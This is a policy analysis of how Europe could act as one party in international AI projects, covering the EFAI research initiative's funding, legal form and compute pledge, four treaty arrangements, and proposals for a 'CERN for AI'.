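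The United States and China, the most powerful AI countries, have also begun to discuss AI without the Union or any European government. They announced a dialogue in September 2026, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

Europeans have shown more public concern about AI governance than about a seat in the US–China dialogue. After the Dublin meeting, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and said EU leaders would return to the issue in February 2027. Xinhua reported no demand from him to join the dialogue. This is only weak evidence that Europe has not asked to join, because leaders could have made the request privately or on another occasion.

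China is also setting up an AI cooperation organisation, WAICO. The Commission said the Union had received no formal invitation to join as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

### Why a pooled project would be different

Double representation has been easy because an extra European signature on a declaration does not disadvantage the other countries. Going by The National's list of Pax Silica members, the Union and five of its member states would have six votes to the United States' one if each member had one vote. Washington would probably object, as it could to the Union's request for 27 votes under the AI convention. In a pooled project, votes would affect who could use the models and how much each partner paid.

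Governments that disagree with the Union have also found it easy to let it sign. France could call Pax Silica colonisation and still let the Union sign, because the signature required nothing from France. If the Union had promised access to a French data centre or licences for French exports, France would have had much more reason to oppose the decision, and the Union could not have kept its promise without French cooperation.

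The Union has already made a promise about AI hardware that it can't easily keep by itself. According to Euronews, the joint statement on the trade deal between the United States and the Union said the Union would buy at least $40 billion (about €37 billion) of American AI chips. That is more than the headline budget for all seven gigafactories, and most of that budget isn't Union money. Companies and national governments would therefore have to place most of the orders, although they weren't parties to the statement. If the purchases fall short, Washington can complain to the Commission, but the Commission can't order Mistral or the German government to buy chips.

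A binding agreement signed by both the Union and its member states could still work if it said who owed what. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the Union and all its member states have joined, required the Union to declare the subjects on which its members had transferred powers to it. If another country asks whether the Union or a member state is responsible and gets no answer within a reasonable time, or gets contradictory answers, both are liable. An AI treaty could copy these rules and add a list of each party's chips, computing hours and payments, so that partners didn't count the same machine twice. None of the AI declarations needed such a list, so Europe has not yet had to negotiate one.

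## Does the European Future AI Initiative make Europe one party?

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is Europe's closest equivalent to such a list. When seven governments and the Commission launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026, they specified how much money and computing time it should receive. They also plan to give it its own legal personality, so the seven countries could act as one party in running an open research laboratory. This is still far from making Europe one party, because the other 20 member states are outside the initiative, the Union will not normally have a vote, and the project includes neither Mistral's models nor the gigafactories.

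### What the founders announced

The initiative's founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to the launch communiqué, the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), they want a non-profit laboratory that practises open science and goes beyond large language models. It would take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have.

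The founders expect more than €1 billion to start the project. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The communiqué names two of them, the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. If the larger figure includes the private money, at least €200 million must come from elsewhere, presumably public budgets. The participating countries are also "planning" to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, but each government still has to find its hours on a particular machine.

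The €800 million may not all be cash. *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026), an article based on information from AMD, describes a combined total of over €800 million in budget and technology contributions. AMD could therefore contribute chips, software or engineers' time, valued at its own prices.

AMD has commercial reasons to take part. Its MI430X chips will power the LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories get chips (eWeek, *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*). Most AI researchers write their software for Nvidia's chips, so AMD would gain a good deal if a large European laboratory became used to AMD's.

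### From a "CERN for AI" to EFAI

The idea goes back to July 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. By February 2025 she was applying the comparison to the gigafactories, calling them a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Process Excellence Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*. The gigafactories would sell computing time to companies and scientists, so they would do little to create a common research laboratory.

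In October 2025 the Commission returned to research with two strategies. The strategy on AI in science created RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to bring together researchers, data, computing power and money. The Apply AI Strategy mainly aimed to get companies and public services to use AI, but it also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to develop more advanced systems in Europe. That initiative led to the Grand Challenge that Domyn's consortium won.

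RAISE is still a pilot. It starts with €107 million and will have more than €3 billion a year by 2028, according to Breizh-info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Breizh-info probably misunderstood the second figure, which matches the Commission's stated aim for all AI spending under Horizon Europe. RAISE would receive only a part of that.

In November 2026 the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) won the competition to run RAISE's pilot virtual institute. Its member centres come from 17 countries, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). ELAI covers more of Europe than EFAI, but it links existing institutes, while EFAI is supposed to build a dedicated laboratory.

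EFAI's design comes from the Frontier AI Initiative. In February 2026 the initiative was planning a non-profit laboratory, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. The early priorities were reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, robots and other physical uses of AI, and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

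The AI Office published an expert report on frontier AI in July. The experts came from AI developers, industry, investors, universities and think tanks, and sat in a forum with representatives of the member states and the Commission. The AI Office said it would rank their recommendations and work with others to carry them out, according to the European Commission. This process brought many groups into the discussion of the plan but did not commit any of them to fund it.

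The Commission started the process, but the money and computers came later, from companies and seven national governments. National leaders gave the laboratory its founding members, and their countries are to supply the computing time.

### How much computing is 100 million GPU-hours?

About 11,400 chips running all year would provide 100 million GPU-hours. EFAI would need somewhat more, because supercomputers stop for maintenance and jobs fail.

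The table compares the pledge with Europe's public machines and the planned gigafactories. The EuroHPC figures come from January slides by Axner (2026), and the figure for a gigafactory's first phase comes from Agence Europe.

| Capacity | Chips | GPU-hours a year | EFAI's pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC machines running in January 2026 | 30,324 | 266 million | 38% |
| The same, plus chips due soon | 57,428 | 503 million | 20% |
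| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 350 million | 29% |
| Large gigafactory, complete | 100,000 | 876 million | 11% |
| All seven gigafactories | 600,000 | 5.3 billion | 2% |

This is a very large request for the existing public machines, but it would be a modest one for the gigafactories. Countries outside EFAI own some of the computing hours on the public machines, and scientists in every field already use them.

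The type of chip matters as much as the number of hours. With H100s running at 40% of peak speed, EFAI could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, roughly seven times the number used to train GPT-4 by Belfield's figures. EuroHPC's older machines include Nvidia A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s for this work, while the chips in LUMI-AI should be several times faster than an H100. A pledge in GPU-hours lets the governments offer either the older or the newer chips, as an ITER-style agreement on computing hours would.

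Even with H100s, using all five years of EFAI's computing time to train a single model would provide about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Forethought's draft treaty would not require approval for a training run of that size. EFAI's 11,400 chips are only about a thousandth of the ten million or more that Belfield expects a frontier run to need by 2030. EFAI can test new methods at a respectable scale, but it can't train a model to compete with the largest American ones unless it finds a way to do so with much less computing power.

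The computing time is still worth about as much as the money. At 2 kilowatts per chip, EFAI's 11,400 chips would use 23 megawatts. At the Mistral chief executive's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt over five years, that capacity would cost about $1.1 billion, or €1 billion. If the governments deliver modern chips, they will provide more than half of EFAI's resources by value, even though private partners provide most of the money.

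EFAI's private commitment averages €160 million a year. At €500,000 per person, including taxes and pensions, that would pay for only 320 researchers and engineers, even if it paid for nothing else. This would be a strong laboratory by university standards, but it would compete for staff with Mistral, which raised nearly four times EFAI's five-year private commitment in one round in September.

### A legal body for seven governments

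The founders have chosen a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, as the legal form. The Union created this form in 2022 for digital projects that several member states want to carry out together. An EDIC can hire staff, sign contracts, go to court and own property, including intellectual property.

A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is much easier to set up than a joint undertaking such as EuroHPC, which needs a Council regulation. Three member states are enough to apply for an EDIC, and the Commission approves it after consulting a committee of all 27 governments. The seven founders have about 60% of the Union's population, enough to block a Council regulation together, but they would need at least eight more governments to pass one.

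The Commission has promised to fast-track the approval. The planned start in the second quarter of 2027 leaves four to seven months to finish the statutes, get them approved, choose a director and recruit the first staff. An earlier AI body, the Alliance for Language Technologies, shows that the form can work. It has been an EDIC since February 2024, and Cordova Morey's slides on the AI factories list support for it among the factories' tasks.

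Under the 2022 law, an assembly of members takes EFAI's main decisions, including on the budget, and appoints a director who represents the consortium legally. A member state can vote only if it contributes money or something else of value. Companies and countries outside the Union can become members if the statutes allow it, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes. AMD and Schwarz Digits could therefore provide most of the cash and still be outvoted on every decision. They may ask for contractual rights in return for their money, such as a say in which chips the laboratory uses.

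The Commission sits in the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by a spending programme that it manages directly. Under the communiqué, the Commission is to fast-track a matching allocation, so it may well get this veto over part of EFAI's work. Even so, the Union would have much less power than it has in EuroHPC, where the Commission holds half the votes.

Other member states can join an EDIC at any time on fair and reasonable terms, which the statutes must specify. Spain, which has one of Europe's main supercomputing centres, could therefore join next year without a new treaty or the consent of any national parliament except perhaps its own. A government that doesn't want to contribute can become an observer.

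The statutes also have to settle who owns the results. Open science means EFAI should publish much of its research, but someone still has to own patents, unpublished model weights and training software. Ownership will matter most when researchers leave to start companies, which EFAI's founders explicitly want. If EFAI gave a start-up valuable technology for less than its market price, the Commission might have to treat the difference as state aid.

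The statutes become binding only when the Commission sets up the consortium, so in early December the seven governments were not yet bound by any rules on ownership, voting weights or the terms for new members, whatever they had agreed among themselves. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). The committee's advice can shape the research programme, but by law the assembly makes the decisions.

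### Whose supercomputers?

The computing hours will have to come from existing public supercomputers at first, because no gigafactory is likely to open before the second half of 2028. Among the founders, Germany hosts JUPITER, Italy hosts Leonardo, Luxembourg hosts MeluXina, and Finland and Poland are both paying for LUMI-AI.

Germany could meet the seven countries' pledge to EFAI with its share of JUPITER alone, but only by taking almost all of that time away from German scientists. JUPITER has about 24,000 advanced chips, and Germany's half of the hours comes to about 105 million GPU-hours a year, slightly more than all seven countries plan to give EFAI. Dividing the pledge among the seven is more realistic, but EFAI would then have to work with several kinds of chip in several places.

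Each government can assign its own computing hours, and EFAI's open research fits EuroHPC's access rules well. If EFAI also wanted some of the Union's hours, countries outside EFAI would have a say through EuroHPC's Governing Board.

A laboratory that kept its models secret or trained them for intelligence services would fit those rules badly, and it could lose the favourable state-aid treatment that independent, published research receives.

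### What stayed outside

Twenty member states are outside EFAI, including Spain, Sweden, Denmark and Ireland. Some may join, but until then they have no obligations under it. The seven founders can't promise a foreign partner computing time or research money from the other twenty, and EFAI gives them no new power to speak for the Union on trade or the AI Act.

The founders treat Europe's existing AI companies as a separate matter. The communiqué calls for continued support for these companies as well as a new laboratory for longer-term research. Mistral keeps its own models and researchers, although EFAI could license a model from the company or work with it.

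Mistral and seven other European companies, including Airbus and BMW, made a joint pledge at the same Paris meeting, but it is separate from EFAI. Their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026), though such estimates are hard to check. The pledge still contrasts with EFAI, because some of Europe's strongest technology companies chose to cooperate through projects they run themselves. Hürriyet Daily News quotes President Macron as saying that Europeans were "clearly convinced that we can win this race", which describes the meeting's combined ambition better than EFAI's budget does.

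The gigafactories also differ from EFAI in members, funding and purpose. Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as participants in the tender for sites with at least 100,000 processors each. Of these, only Germany and Italy helped found EFAI. The Netherlands helped found EFAI but was not on the list of states in the gigafactory procurement. Europe's governments have therefore formed a different coalition for each project, and a foreign partner that wanted both the laboratory and the large data centres would have to deal with at least two coalitions.

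EFAI could become a gigafactory customer later. France has said it will order €100 million of computing capacity from a site in France for its public administrations, including research and hospitals. Going by Mistral's costs, that sum would buy roughly 50 million GPU-hours, or half a year of EFAI's planned supply.

### Could EFAI sign an agreement with a foreign project?

Once it exists, EFAI will be able to sign contracts with anyone, including laboratories outside the Union. For example, it could agree to run joint safety experiments with LawZero, the Canadian non-profit laboratory that Germany helps to fund. EFAI's director would sign the agreement, and EFAI could promise its researchers' time, the use of its results and any computing hours its members allowed it to share.

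EFAI could not sign a treaty on behalf of its members. An EDIC gets its legal capacity from EU law and the national laws of the member states, and neither allows it to take on obligations for France or Germany. If EFAI broke a contract, the foreign partner could sue EFAI but could not demand that the seven governments cover the loss. Unless the statutes provide otherwise, a member's liability is limited to what it has contributed, and the Union is not liable at all.

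EFAI could safely promise only what it already has, whereas Euratom had to find more money when ITER's costs rose. A partner planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars would want more, so it would ask the seven governments to sign as well. EFAI would then be their agency, much as ESA is for the European governments in the Space Station.

A foreign government could instead join EFAI. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, thinks Canadian, Swiss and British participants could bring valuable talent, money and infrastructure to the Frontier AI Initiative. Canada might well accept a minority of the votes, since it has already joined EuroHPC, which gave its researchers and start-ups access to JUPITER and the other EU-funded supercomputers (Loupia 2026, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*). It would be surprising if the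 United States did the same, because it would have far more chips than the other members combined but fewer votes, and the Union could change the governing law without its consent.

EFAI might still be useful in a larger project that had a civilian research branch. Foreign partners could deal with one European laboratory on published work, such as methods for testing models or training them more cheaply, and with governments on the rest. But the laboratory would give those governments little bargaining power, because other countries can read its published results without giving anything in return.

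### Is it too small and too late?

In November, before the governments launched EFAI, 54 European researchers and entrepreneurs, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, called on EU leaders to increase AI investment radically in the next seven-year budget, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026). Sankowski, who now advises EFAI, was among them, according to Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI* (2026). Their letter was not about EFAI, but its argument applies, because a little over €1 billion is not a radical increase and most of it comes from companies.

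The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied by inviting leading scientists and entrepreneurs to a summit in Warsaw in early 2027, according to Money.pl's *Tusk zaprasza czołowych inżynierów* (2026). Two weeks later, Poland became a founder of EFAI. The summit gives the critics access to one of the seven governments, but the money they want depends on all 27 EU governments.

Timing is a more serious worry than the budget. Two days before the launch, Euronews' *Raport wysłannika UE* (2026) reported an EU envoy's conclusion that Europe had 12 to 18 months to stay in the race with the United States and China. Nobody can know such a deadline precisely, but if it is roughly right, four to seven of those months will have passed before EFAI opens. A new laboratory then usually needs at least a year to hire people and produce important results.

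The founders answer that EFAI should not copy the large companies. CFG makes the same case for the Frontier AI Initiative, arguing that a laboratory protected from commercial pressure to "release or perish" can try research methods that profit-seeking companies neglect. This is a reasonable defence of a public research laboratory, since a few hundred good people with 11,400 chips could plausibly discover something important. It is a weaker defence if the aim is to give Europe a strong position in a pooled frontier project soon, because the other governments would be negotiating over capacity that already exists.

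Funding several overlapping projects may also waste scarce talent. Sankowski's institute is a partner in ELAI while he advises EFAI, and both projects will need the same researchers and supercomputers. Shared advisers could help the two divide the work. But RAISE answers to the Commission and EFAI will answer to seven governments, so no single body can decide which of them gets a researcher or a machine that both need.

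## Which arrangement could make Europe one party, and should it?

A foreign partner would want Europeans to settle such conflicts before it signed anything. It would ask who could promise a given machine or researcher, and who would be responsible if the promise failed. There are four realistic arrangements: the Union could sign alone, the Union and all 27 member states could sign a mixed agreement, a coalition of willing governments could sign a treaty with the Union as a partner, or a joint body could sign for its members. None of them can commit a private lab against its owners' will. The coalition could probably deliver most of the other resources soonest, though many smaller countries might be left out.

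### An invented request

The following request is invented, to compare the four on equal terms. An international AI project asks each party for:

- 50,000 advanced AI chips for five years
- €2 billion a year
- the models and staff of one frontier lab
- common safety rules, with inspections to check them

The chips would supply 438 million GPU-hours a year, while all of EuroHPC's machines could supply 266 million a year as of January 2026. A party could rent the chips instead of owning them, once somebody has built the data centre. The chips would cost about €4.3 billion over five years, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip and the Mistral chief executive's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. Adding €10 billion in cash brings the request to roughly €14 billion, or nearly €3 billion a year. Buying Mistral at its latest valuation would cost another €21 billion.

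Finding a lab that wanted to take part would be cheaper. Governments could run a competition like the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, but with a larger prize and a requirement that the winner work for the international project. Under any of the four arrangements, the lab would have to sign its own contract, and its researchers could still resign.

### The Union signs alone

The Commission would ask the Council for a mandate, negotiate, and go back to the Council for permission to sign. Parliament would then have to consent before the Council concluded the agreement. For a mainly civilian project, the Council would need 15 governments representing 65% of the Union's population to agree at each stage.

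Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* has two provisions that would help with AI. In an urgent case, Parliament and the Council can agree on a deadline for Parliament's vote. The Council can also authorize the negotiator to accept later changes on the Union's behalf if the agreement has a simplified procedure for making them. Europe could then swap one type of chip for a newer one without ratifying the agreement again.

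€2 billion a year is about 15% of Horizon Europe's current annual budget. It would be 8% under the Commission's proposal of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034. Until the governments accept that proposal, the Union can make a firm promise only to the end of 2027.

The Union could almost supply the chips, but only by taking all its computing time on EuroHPC's machines away from the scientists and small companies that use them now, and by counting gigafactories that don't exist yet. Its share of EuroHPC's machines, including chips due soon, is equivalent to at most 28,700 chips, and its committed funding for the gigafactories might buy the use of 20,000 more.

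Only the Union could accept safety rules for models on the European market. It would be harder for the Union to accept inspections. The Commission can test models under the AI Act, but the Union would probably need a new law to let foreign inspectors into private data centres, and national security services would have to help protect any secrets the inspectors saw.

The Union would be liable for a broken promise even if a member state had caused the breach. If Spain, for example, turned the inspectors away, the Commission could sue it. But under Article 260, reproduced on EUR-Lex, the Court can normally fine a country only after that country has ignored a first judgment, so the partners might wait years for their inspection.

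No member state could leave the agreement by itself, because EU law would bind it while it stayed in the Union. The Union could withdraw on whatever terms the agreement set.

### A mixed agreement

A mixed agreement adds 27 national ratifications to the Union's procedure. The Council still needs only a qualified majority for the Union's part, but each member state decides whether to approve its own part. If the agreement requires every party to ratify before it takes effect, any country can block it.

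In return, everyone who controls public computing time in the Union would be a party. The Union and the governments could list what each owed, for example 20,000 chips from the Union and 10,000 from Germany. They could divide the cash the same way. If the Union paid half and the governments split the other half in proportion to national income, Germany would owe roughly €250 million a year and Malta about €1 million. Malta would have to ratify a treaty even though its contribution would be negligible.

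Inspections are the best reason to choose this form, and there is a precedent. In 1973 Euratom and its seven members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Euratom already had its own inspectors, who under the agreement check nuclear material alongside the IAEA's. In an AI agreement, the Commission's AI Office could work with foreign inspectors in the same way, while governments handled the secrets. The nuclear agreement took almost four years to enter into force.

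The list of contributions would determine who is liable. Without a list, the partners could end up asking both the EU and Germany for the same missing chips.

A government could withdraw from its own part of a mixed agreement, as several did from the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Italy left at the start of 2016, France, Germany and Poland in 2023, and the Union only in 2025. A government that left an AI agreement would take its chips and money with it, but would still be bound by the Union's part.

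### A coalition of governments with the Union as partner

The willing governments would negotiate a treaty with the outside partners, and each would ratify it in its own way. The treaty could take effect for them once a few had ratified, as the Space Station agreement could. Governments outside the coalition would have no vote on it. The Union would join through a separate agreement, or by taking part in the coalition's research programme under Article 185.

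Article 184 is another, little-used route under EU law. It allows a "supplementary" research programme that only some member states join and finance, possibly with Union money. Parliament and the Council adopt the programme with the agreement of the states concerned. The Union also sets rules on access for other member states, which would give them some protection.

If the seven founders of EFAI formed the coalition and gave the project the 100 million GPU-hours a year that they plan to give EFAI, they would cover 23% of the chips. Renting the rest would cost about €3.3 billion over five years. Together with the cash contribution, they would need about €2.7 billion a year. Germany alone budgets about €43 billion a year for research, so the seven could afford this, but their parliaments would have to approve the money.

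The Union would still have to sign the safety rules, which would give the other 20 governments some bargaining power, because the seven would need at least eight of them to get the Union's agreement through the Council. Those eight would be accepting inspections of their companies for a project they didn't belong to, and would probably want access to its models in return.

Each government would be liable only for its own share unless the treaty made them jointly responsible. Outside partners would have good reason to insist on joint responsibility, since otherwise they would have to replace a defaulting government's chips themselves. Under Article 273, the coalition's members could take disputes with each other to the Court of Justice by special agreement, if the dispute related to the subject matter of the EU treaties. That article covers only member states, so a coalition that included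 Britain or Norway would need another way to settle disputes, such as arbitration.

A government could leave after giving the notice the treaty required. The Space Station agreement requires one year, which would be short for a project that depended on five years of chip supplies. The treaty could require a departing government to keep paying for chips the coalition had already ordered.

### A joint body that signs for its members

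To create a joint undertaking, the Council would consult the European Parliament and adopt a regulation by qualified majority. The members would then assign chips and money to the new body, and its director would sign an agreement with the project. The Council could authorise the body to make agreements with foreign governments, as EuroHPC can for the gigafactories.

A joint undertaking would be good at delivering compute, since it could rent chips at several sites and offer the partners a single supply. It could also hire researchers or admit a company as a member. But it could not make laws, so the Union would still have to sign for Europe on the safety rules.

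The body would back its promises with its own assets, which might not be enough. In 1985 the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that propped up the price of tin, ran out of money and left its creditors with large losses. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments. A careful partner would therefore ask the members of a European body for a guarantee, and each government might need its parliament's approval to give one.

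Members could also leave too easily. EuroHPC's statutes, also on EUR-Lex, let any member withdraw with six months' notice, although it must still meet any obligations EuroHPC approved or incurred before the notice. The Governing Board can expel a member that doesn't meet its obligations. A body that promised chips for five years would have to bind its members for that long.

| | Union alone | Mixed agreement | Coalition with the Union | Joint body |
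|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | Nearly, by displacing current users | Union and national shares on a list | Members' computing hours and rented chips | What members assign or pay for |
| €2 billion a year | Firm only to the end of 2027 | Union and 27 national budgets | Members' budgets and any Union share | Members' contributions |
| One lab | Contract with the lab | Contract with the lab | Contract with the lab | Contract, or the company becomes a member |
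| Rules and inspections | Union, with national help on secrets | Union and member states together | Union for the rules, members for secrets | Union signs separately |
| Votes needed | Qualified majority in the Council, Parliament's consent | The same, and 27 national ratifications | Each member's ratification, and the Union's procedure for its part | Qualified majority in the Council |
| Who is liable | The Union | Whoever the list names | Each member, or all jointly | The body, unless members give guarantees |
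| How a state leaves | Only by leaving the Union | Withdraws from its own part | Notice under the treaty | Notice under the statutes |

### The "CERN for AI" proposal

The most detailed plan for a joint body is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025). The body's main purpose would be to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. It would study how models work, train large ones, apply them to public problems and develop hardware. The plan is for Europe and close allies, and doesn't include the United States, but it shows what a European party with its own frontier lab might look like.

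It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, according to the International Center for Future Generations' earlier report, *CERN for AI*. That is €10–12 billion a year, almost as much as the whole of Horizon Europe. About €25 billion of the total would go into data centres. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls for some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five linked campuses. Each superchip has two AI processors, which makes about 400,000 processors, eight times the 50,000 chips in the invented request.

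The Union, governments and companies would provide most of the money in advance. Companies could also pay for particular research programmes, and the institution could license its models and rent out spare computing time. But the think tank estimates that AI chips last about four years, so governments would have to find another large sum soon after the first.

Each country would have one seat on the board, held by a political appointee. The Commission might also get a seat, but it would vote only to break ties. Petropoulos and colleagues would weight votes partly by investment and require a supermajority for major decisions. Companies could advise but not vote. The board would choose the director and set strategy, and the director's team would make daily decisions.

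This gives the Commission much less power than it has in EuroHPC, where it holds half the votes. It would be very unlikely to accept that if it were supplying several billion euros a year. Board votes would probably be the hardest part of the plan to negotiate. The Commission would start from a strong position, because the Council can create a joint undertaking only if the Commission proposes it.

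Universities and companies outside the institution would do much of the research, under programme directors with broad freedom. The plan takes this from ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet. Permanent staff at a secure site would do the sensitive work. At first the institution would publish its models openly. It would license more dangerous models to trusted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines and sell only access.

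The founding members would be countries in the Union and the wider European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The think tank expects those last three to bring talent and substantial money, and notes that Canada is already paying €99.3 million to take part in Horizon Europe. Other countries could become partial members, paying less and seeing only less sensitive work. Unlike ITER's members, full members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology or obstructed the institution.

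The Good Lobby, a non-profit, compared six legal models for the think tank: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the research consortia that countries can form under EU law, and Imec, a Belgian chip research institute. Among other requirements, the institution had to be able to pay competitive salaries, take public and private money, sell products, admit non-EU countries as full members and start quickly. The Good Lobby preferred a joint undertaking under Article 187.

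The Centre for Future Generations rejects an organisation like CERN because its treaty would take too long. EuroHPC, by contrast, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. The Centre also rejects the European Research Council's model because the council, which awards grants to scientists, can't act as a separate legal entity or do joint research with companies.

The ten-month figure makes EuroHPC's setup look a little faster than it was, since the Commission ran it for almost two more years before it became independent. Hiring was also slow, with only 36 staff by the end of 2023, according to auditors cited in the plan, which calls EuroHPC's governance a cautionary tale. Even if a joint undertaking is created quickly, it may recruit slowly, and an AI lab can do little until it has staff.

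The Centre for Future Generations later applied the same reasoning to RAISE, the Commission's programme for AI in science. Its paper *RAISE the bar* recommends making the programme independent of the Commission, perhaps as a joint undertaking, so that it could pay enough to attract the best researchers. EFAI's founders have instead chosen an EDIC, which was easier to set up but gives them far less money than the Centre wanted.

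### A treaty and a single site

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" when it compares its projects to CERN. They want a coalition of member states and like-minded countries to found a true CERN for AI by treaty, independent of both the Commission and industry. Researchers would come from all the member countries and later take home what they had learned. CESAER, an association of technical universities, promotes their argument in *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) and says Europe needs more than computing sites spread across the continent.

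The think tank's plan falls short of these standards because its institution would have no treaty of its own, would take private money, and could have its computers on as many as five campuses.

The two sides are closer on location than this suggests. Hoos and Irgens's organisation, CAIRNE, wants a central hub supported by a network of research centres, according to science-diplomacy.eu's *How to lobby for large international science projects*. Petropoulos and colleagues also want to concentrate sensitive work in one place and spread the rest. It makes sense to have the researchers together, but the chips can be elsewhere, because access to cheap electricity matters more for their location than being near the researchers.

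There is more disagreement about the treaty. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* reports that CERN took more than four years to go from the first speech proposing it to full ratification. More than two years passed before 11 countries signed a first agreement. Once drafting began, the convention and the financing took 13 months to settle, and ratification took about another year. A similar delay now would mean a treaty in 2031, though governments that started drafting at once might finish in about two years. But a treaty could protect a laboratory from the next dispute over the Union's budget, and the Council could not rewrite it without the other members.

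Relying on public money alone would also be difficult. CAIRNE, under its former name CLAIRE, asked for €100 billion between 2024 and 2029, according to *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024). EFAI is starting with about a hundredth of that, mostly from companies. Renda also describes Robert Praas's proposal to start with a Commission-led project to build a European language model and let it grow into a CERN for AI. Governments could take the same approach with EFAI by using the EDIC now and negotiating a treaty while the laboratory operates.

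### The case for the Union

Supporters of a single Union seat first point to scale. Renda argues that the United States is one country with one industrial policy, while many European countries are each trying to build their own champions. By 2024, American start-ups had received more than 60% of the venture capital invested in AI, and European ones, including British companies, only 6%. The Commission argued similarly in its 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

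Signing as one party would not give Europe more chips. Member states spend almost ten times as much on research as Horizon Europe does, so the Union can provide scale only if governments agree to channel funding through it.

Another argument is that a united Europe would get better terms. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands made this argument about Pax Silica. If member states negotiated separately, a project that wanted ASML's cooperation could offer the Netherlands a founding seat, then offer France a lower contribution if it accepted the Dutch terms. Each government might gain a little while Europe as a whole got less than it would have by negotiating together.

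But Germany and the Netherlands also signed Pax Silica on their own behalf. Governments are most willing to present a united front when they can also keep their own seats. The Council could limit separate bargaining by giving the Union's negotiators an early mandate, since governments would then have a duty to cooperate with them. In research, however, the Union can't simply forbid a member state to contribute.

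### The case for the capitals

The member states first argue that whoever pays for something should control it, a point ten governments made in their January 2026 statement on the gigafactories. According to a compromise text of the Council of the European Union (2025), governments had already changed the voting rules during the negotiations to give themselves a suitable say over the sites, and had tightened the safeguards on foreign participants.

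This is a good argument for giving governments votes on how their own money and machines are used. It is weaker for Mistral, which belongs to its founders and investors, so France can't claim a seat as its owner.

Security is a stronger argument for national seats, because the treaties leave national security to the member states and it would constantly come up in a project with secret models. But this supports seats for the few governments with large intelligence services better than it supports 27 seats, since most member states would depend on others for security expertise, just as the Union would.

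Governments can also argue that they are faster, as Germany was in reaching agreements with Canada, but those agreements involved only a non-binding text and a modest sum. A binding treaty would take longer, as European governments' long delay over the Space Station agreement showed.

Accountability to national parliaments matters most when the cost is uncertain. In 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let the country join the eurozone's permanent rescue fund on two conditions. Germany's liability could not exceed €190 billion without its own representative's agreement, and the fund's secrecy rules could not keep the German parliament uninformed. An AI project could easily break similar conditions, because its costs could rise quickly and its results would be secret.

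Petropoulos and colleagues give their board to national representatives partly for this reason. They want the public to be able to hold those representatives responsible for major decisions, but not for daily management. The European Parliament can provide some of the same control, because a large agreement signed by the Union would need its consent. It would only have to be consulted on a joint undertaking, so that arrangement, which could start quickly, has the weakest parliamentary control at Union level.

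### The case for a coalition

The seven governments behind EFAI did not wait for the other 20, and Hoos and Irgens also want a coalition to start without everyone. A larger group is possible. According to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026), 19 member states are taking part in IPCEI-AI, the industrial project of September 2026, which should bring more than €10 billion into European AI technology. The invented request is for the same amount in cash over five years. But in IPCEI-AI each government keeps control of its own grants, which makes agreement much easier.

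Smaller countries have reason to worry about being left out. Of the member states with fewer than six million people, only Finland and Luxembourg helped found EFAI. Renda reports that private AI research spending and venture capital go mainly to London, Munich, Paris and Eindhoven, and a coalition of rich countries could widen the gap. Estonia or Slovenia might then have to follow the project's safety rules without any say in what it built.

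The coalition could reduce the problem by letting others join later for a fair price. The Union could also buy a share for all 27 countries. If it paid a quarter of the costs, it could reserve a quarter of the computing time and model access for their users, as it does with its hours on EuroHPC's machines. This would probably also help the coalition win the votes it needed in the Council.

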